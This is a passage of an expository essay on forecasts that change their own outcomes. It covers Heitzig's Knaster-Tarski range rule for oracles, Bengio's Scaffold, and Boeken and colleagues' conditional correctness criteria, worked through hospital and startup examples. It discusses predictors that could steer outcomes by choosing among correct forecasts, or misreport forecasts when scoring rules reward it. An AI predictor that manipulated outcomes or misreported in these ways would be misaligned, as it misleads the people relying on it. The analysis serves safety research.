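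On the backtracking reading, the imagined world also contains whatever would have led someone to ask a question and then not read the reply. Perhaps the founder's company had already failed, or the winter was so mild that the director lost interest. The forecast then leaves out the effect of reading it and also changes the circumstances that made the asker ask, so she can't correct it just by adding back the effect of reading. A director who hears 0.27 in a severe season would have to know how the predictor had explained the unread forecast, and undo that inference, before she could use her knowledge of hospital beds. The objection is therefore much more damaging to the 2025 proposal, which conditions on the absence of influence, than to a forecast that intervenes to remove it.

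### A range that starts from a refusal

Heitzig instead proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, selected by a rule that leaves it no choice. In the full version of the founder's example, announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that the company's actual chance. The 80% is unstable. If the oracle started slightly below it and kept updating its answer to match the result, the answer would fall to 10%, and if it started slightly above, the answer would rise to 90%. If the oracle declined to answer, the company's chance would be 40%.

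He first considers requiring only that the chance of success lie somewhere in the set the oracle announces, once it has been announced. This is too weak, because the set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% can both qualify, so the oracle would still have to choose. The full range from 0% to 100% always qualifies and is useless. He therefore adds a requirement about readers who narrow the set down and act as though the oracle had announced only the narrower part. Whatever a reader narrows it to, the resulting chance must lie in the original set, and every value in the set must result from some such narrowing.

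Many sets can meet this condition too, but a theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that one of them is contained in all the others. The oracle reports this smallest set, and Heitzig shows how to construct it, starting from the empty set and using a formula for how the founder and her investors react to each announcement.

1. If the oracle announces nothing, the chance is 40%, so 40% goes into the set.
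2. Announcing 40% makes the chance 31%, so 31% goes in.
3. Announcing 31% alone makes it 23%, and announcing 31% and 40% together makes it 27%, so both go in.
4. The process continues until no reading of the set leads to a value outside it.

The second step shows why his objection matters in practice. A no-influence forecast of 40% would stop being true as soon as the founder and her investors read it.

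The finished set contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%. Because this is awkward to report, Heitzig also considers answers that must be unbroken ranges. He proves that, under two conditions, the answer runs from the no-answer baseline to the self-fulfilling value that someone would reach by starting there and asking repeatedly. A higher single forecast must never lead to a lower chance, and a range must never provoke a reaction outside those its individual values would provoke. Both conditions would hold if everyone reacted to the midpoint of the range, and the founder would then hear "between 10% and 40%". If nobody reacts to the announcement, the set shrinks to a single ordinary probability.

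This answer doesn't tell the founder that a confident announcement could have made 90% come true. Heitzig accepts this because, he argues, a person who honestly starts from the baseline would never reach 90%. He also offers a wider version that must include every self-fulfilling value, which gives the founder 10% to 90%. He leaves open which version is better. Both follow rules fixed in advance, so he suggests the construction to Bengio and colleagues as a criterion for their Scaffold. It would have to be adapted, because their Scaffold releases one number rather than a set.

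The rule takes the choice away from the oracle, but its result depends heavily on the baseline. If everyone reacts to the midpoint, a baseline of 75%, just below the unstable value, gives a range of 10% to 75%, while a baseline of 85% gives a range of 85% to 90%. The baseline describes a world in which the oracle gives no answer. It is therefore similar to the no-influence forecast that Heitzig rejects as an answer, yet it largely determines the answer his rule gives.

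The baseline also has two readings. Suppose the oracle mostly declines to answer when a company's accounts look doubtful. A predictor that conditions on its own refusal would infer that this company's accounts are probably doubtful, and might lower the baseline from 85% to 75%. A predictor that treats the refusal as an intervention would not revise its estimate of the accounts. Heitzig's proofs work for either baseline, as he says, but the founder would hear very different answers. His advice to treat the report as an intervention whenever the oracle models the report's causes matters most here.

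Another problem is that the construction needs an estimate of how people would react to every announcement the oracle might make, but we can observe only their reactions to the one it did make. Heitzig lists this among his open questions. Fornasiere and colleagues have the same problem with their training questions about different values of q.

### Forecasts for the action nobody took

A conditional forecast, like the Covid-19 one with and without distancing, avoids the false premise. "The chance of overflow if you postpone nothing" is close to a no-influence forecast, but the director can still make its premise true after reading it. However, she will take only one of the actions, so nobody sees what would have followed the others.

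Boeken and colleagues define correctness differently for actions that may follow the forecast and actions that never do. For an action that may follow, the number is correct if it matches the frequency of the outcome among the cases in which the reader takes that action, that is, if it conditions on the action. For an action that never follows, there are no such cases, and the correct number is the probability of the outcome if an intervention set the action. They also prove when a forecast that is correct in both respects is certain to exist. If a developer knows only the causal diagram, the guarantee holds exactly when the action blocks every path between the forecast and the outcome. The forecast then affects the outcome only through the action, and no common cause connects the action to the outcome.

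The season can be such a common cause at the hospital. Suppose the director also looks at how many staff are off sick. If the forecast chance of overflow without postponement is above 0.3, she always postpones. Otherwise she postpones only in severe seasons. The season is not an input to the predictor.

| Forecast | What she does | Overflow if she postpones | Overflow if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
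| Alarming | Always postpones | 0.25 | 0.50 (never happens) |
| Reassuring | Postpones only in severe seasons | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Both rows are correct forecasts under the definition. After the alarming one, she postpones operations every winter and the wards overflow in a quarter of winters, as forecast. She never does otherwise, so the definition requires the 0.50 to match the result of an intervention, and it does. After the reassuring one, she postpones in every severe winter and no mild one, so the frequencies match again. But this forecast makes postponing look harmful, as the auditor's reading of the records did, and the wards overflow in 30% of winters instead of 25%. The predictor's choice between the two correct forecasts would therefore affect how many patients end up in the corridors.

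Adding the season to the conditions removes the choice. For a severe season, the predictor then reports 0.8 without postponement and 0.4 with it. For a mild season, it reports 0.2 without postponement and 0.1 with it. These numbers are right whatever the director does after reading them, because conditioning on the season and her decision blocks every path from the forecast to the wards. The founder has no comparable list of conditions, because her forecast works through the confidence of many people, and a conditional forecast would have to specify how each of them responded.

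Even when exactly one conditional forecast is correct, a predictor may not report it. Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring rules generally fail to reward correct forecasts once forecasts influence outcomes, as in Othman and Sandholm's example, where a false report halved a decision maker's chances. They identify two remedies. One applies to settings with a decision maker, under conditions on the causal diagram. The other scores the forecast by an estimate of its distance from the probabilities it brings about. The probability given for an action that never follows the forecast is especially easy to misreport, because no outcome ever contradicts it. For the director who always postpones after an alarming forecast, this probability is the 0.50 that persuades her to postpone.
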